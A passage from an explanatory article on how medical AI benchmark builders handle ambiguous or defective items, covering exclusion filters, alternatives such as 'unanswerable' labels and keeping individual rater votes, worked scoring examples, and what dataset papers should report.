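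Zheng and colleagues removed those items by subject, whereas an exclusion rule removes items by how confused they look. The effect could be similar if confused reports share a subject or a style of writing. For example, a cap on discrepancies would remove many reports from a radiologist who hedges heavily, leaving few examples of that style to train a system on. Irvin and colleagues found a milder effect with CheXpert, where ignoring uncertain labels made their system worse at ranking X-rays with enlarged hearts above those without.

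There are also better reasons to exclude items from training data. A wrong label can teach the system a mistake, and removing it may lose little if a large dataset has many other examples of the same finding. Experts also can't read every suspicious item in a dataset that large. In *Aloe-Vision*, Guasch-Martí, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026) removed 541,237 samples from the data for a medical model that answers questions about images, after finding questions that did not match their answers and images with the answer written on them.

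Guasch-Martí and colleagues filtered samples using a quality score from 1 to 5, assigned by a large model, and perplexity, a measure of how unexpected the answer was under a smaller model's predictions. Very low perplexity often meant that the answer was trivial, and very high perplexity suggested that it was wrong or noisy. They sensibly set separate thresholds for each source after looking at examples from both ends of the scale, but a correct answer about a rare disease may also have high perplexity under a small model. Checking a few hundred removed samples, grouped by disease, would show whether the filter had removed many cases of rare diseases.

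Test sets are usually small enough for experts to examine every proposed removal. A builder can therefore reasonably use a rough automatic filter for training data and require a person to confirm each exclusion from the test data.

### Alternatives to removal

If a question has no answer, the builder can make "unanswerable" an allowed label, as Ye and colleagues did with "N/A" on MedCalc-Bench. An item that looked broken then becomes a useful test, because real notes also lack values that a calculation needs, and a system that invents the missing number is dangerous. This doesn't work for damage that would never occur in practice, such as a report that the builder's own software cut in half.

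The builder can accept several answers for an ambiguous item, as *DDx-TRACE* does in one of its measures. After each scan, the model lists four possible diagnoses with probabilities that add up to 1. The measure adds the probabilities of the correct diagnosis and any clinically acceptable alternatives, then subtracts the rest. A model that puts 50% on the correct diagnosis, 30% on an acceptable alternative and 20% on wrong ones would score 0.5 + 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.6. A score based only on the correct diagnosis would count the acceptable alternative as an error.

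Builders can also keep the experts' individual labels. Rashid and colleagues point to a growing view among language researchers that disagreement between labellers can reflect legitimate differences in interpretation, which a majority label hides. In medicine, keeping these labels could save a lot of data. In the chest X-ray studies described earlier, five radiologists disagreed about atelectasis in 268 of 500 cases, so requiring unanimity would remove more than half of the test cases.

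Suppose three of five radiologists mark atelectasis as present. One model gives it a probability of 60% and another gives it 95%. If the reference is the majority label, "present" counts as 1, and the squared errors are (1 − 0.60)² = 0.16 and (1 − 0.95)² = 0.0025, so the second model scores much better. If the reference is the share of radiologists who marked it present, 0.6, the squared errors are 0 and 0.12, and the first model scores better.

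Which score is fairer depends on the question. When readers judge whether a sentence expresses doubt, there may be no right answer beyond what competent readers think. But part of a lung has either collapsed or not, and a later CT scan might show that the two dissenting radiologists were right. Five opinions are also only a rough guide to what experts in general would say, since three votes out of five are compatible with a true share anywhere from about 15% to 95%. Keeping the votes takes almost no effort, though, and allows other researchers to calculate both scores.

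Hard but answerable cases can go into a separate set with its own score, as in MedPRMBench. The main score then stays comparable with earlier work, and readers can still see which models do badly on difficult cases. The 20 contradictory cases in *DDx-TRACE* are in the public release, so they could form such a set, but someone would first have to decide which answers to accept.

If the builder can't label all the dropped items, labelling an audit sample of them narrows the range of possible scores. Suppose experts label a random 40 of the 100 dropped reports in the earlier example, and the first model is right on 24. Each of the 40 counts as 2.5 dropped reports, using the same weighting as in an audit of agreed items. The model's estimated score on the full set is 91.5%, with a margin of about 1.2 points if the labels on the kept reports are correct. Without the sample, the range was ten points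 wide.

Labelling the 40 reports at 40 seconds each takes less than half an hour, or perhaps an hour or two if the reports really are confusing. If the second model is right on 32 of the 40, its estimate is 92.6%. A 1.1-point lead is too small to trust with a sample this size, but the experts' labels would at least show that the published ranking is in doubt.

### What a dataset paper should report

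Medical researchers have often left uninterpretable test results out of their reports. Fewer than half of the 487 studies that Rutjes and colleagues examined reported how many there were, so Rutjes and colleagues could not study the effect of excluding them. Some newer guidelines cover such results. Under the *PRIDASE 2024 guidelines for reporting diagnostic accuracy studies in endodontics*, for example, authors should describe how they handled ambiguous results from either the test or the reference standard.

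A dataset paper should state the exact exclusion rule and whether the builder chose it before or after seeing any model's scores. It should also give the number of items before and after each step, and the number removed for each reason. If the rule caps the number of discrepancies per report, the most useful addition is a tally of all reports by number of discrepancies. Readers can then see how many reports a cap of four or six would have removed, and whether reports with no discrepancies were kept.

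If an expert has looked at a sample of the dropped items, the paper should state how many were defective, ambiguous, hard or mishandled by the model. It should also name the model whose output triggered the exclusions, since they may have raised the scores of that model and related ones. The dataset builder should release the dropped items with all their labels and a field giving the reason for removal, unless patient privacy or a licence prevents it. Even then, the counts can be published.

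The paper should report each model's accuracy on the kept items together with *d*, so that readers can work out the highest and lowest possible accuracy on the full set. If the dropped items have labels, it should also report the accuracy on them. It should state the number of items scored next to the headline size of the dataset. The abstract of *DDx-TRACE*, for example, describes an evaluation over 211 cases, but the experiments used 191, a number given only in the section on annotation.
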